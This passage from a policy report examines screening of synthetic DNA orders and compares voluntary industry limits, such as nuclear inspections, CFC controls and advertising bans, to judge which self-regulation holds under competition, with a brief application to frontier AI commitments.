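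### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order compete on price and speed, and some of what they sell could help a customer build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members screen the genes customers order against a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. They also check customers' identities, have specialists examine suspicious matches, and keep records for years. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes.

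Software does most of the screening cheaply, but specialists must still examine suspicious matches, many of which are harmless. The cost of their work does not fall as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 5% to the price of a $100 gene but 25% to that of a $20 one. A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and honest customers lose nothing by choosing it.

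DNA suppliers outside the consortium may screen orders less carefully or not at all, and screening can fail even when companies do it. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening by 80% of the industry gives much less than 80% of the protection that screening by all of it would.

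The American government has moved slowly towards requiring screening. Its guidance since 2010 has been voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration decided to require researchers with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI plan that July again proposed to make screening a condition of federal funding. Like the 1976 rules on genetic engineering, such a condition would not cover buyers who use private money. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to make screening a legal duty for any supplier selling in the EU.

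### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with those of industries that accepted limits. Two of these cases do not strictly involve voluntary limits. Rating agencies relied on their reputations to keep them honest, and the law requires emissions tests, which the state left private firms to carry out.

| Case | Firms or laboratories | Could others see a breach? | Sanction | Legal backing | Outcome |
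|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant inspections | Several dozen utilities | Yes, during visits | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | Indirect, through the regulator | Lasted, and safety improved |
| Pause in genetic engineering | A few laboratories | Partly | Disapproval of colleagues | None | Held for seven months |
| Genetic engineering rules | Many laboratories | Partly | Loss of federal grants | Condition of grants | Mostly held, with some breaches |
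| CFC limits | A few large producers | Yes, from sales records and air samples | Quotas and trade bans | Treaty and national laws | Near-complete phase-out |
| Cigarette advertising | Six large companies | Yes, immediately | Federal penalties | Federal law | Left television, moved elsewhere |
| Spirits advertising | A few large distillers | Yes, immediately | None in practice | None | Lasted 48 years on television, then collapsed |
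| Responsible Care before certification | 130 to 160 members | Rarely | Expulsion, never used | None | Members cut pollution no faster than others |
| Credit ratings | Three large agencies | Only years later | Loss of reputation | Little for much of the period | Possibly less reliable with more competition |
| Emissions tests | 11,423 stations | Rarely | Loss of licence | State law | More lenient where rivals were close |
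| DNA screening | Dozens of members, others outside | Only with test orders | Weak | Mostly voluntary guidance | Widespread but incomplete |

The firmest limits combined a visible breach with a penalty from someone outside the competition. This fits King's view that successful programmes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members. Having few competitors was not enough to protect a limit. Three agencies dominated credit ratings, and a handful of large distillers could all see Seagram's advertisements, but none could make Seagram stop. Legal backing was not enough either, since New York's garages broke the law when no one could see. The White House accord has no penalties, so by King's standard it looks more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear inspections.

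The table can't show how often voluntary limits survive competition, because researchers and journalists chose most of these cases because they were striking. Suppose 100 industries adopt a limit and 30 keep it. If historians write about half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will find 15 successes and 7 failures, and may conclude that such limits usually work. If scandals attract more attention than quiet compliance, readers may make the opposite mistake. The table also omits industries whose companies never agreed on a limit.

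The industries that try to limit themselves are also unusual. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes emerged only in industries the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Frontier AI arguably fits that description, but a code that works for chemical companies under public suspicion may not work for an industry that people trust. Ten cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Legal backing and strong penalties nearly always came together, so we can't tell from the table whether strong penalties would have worked without the law.
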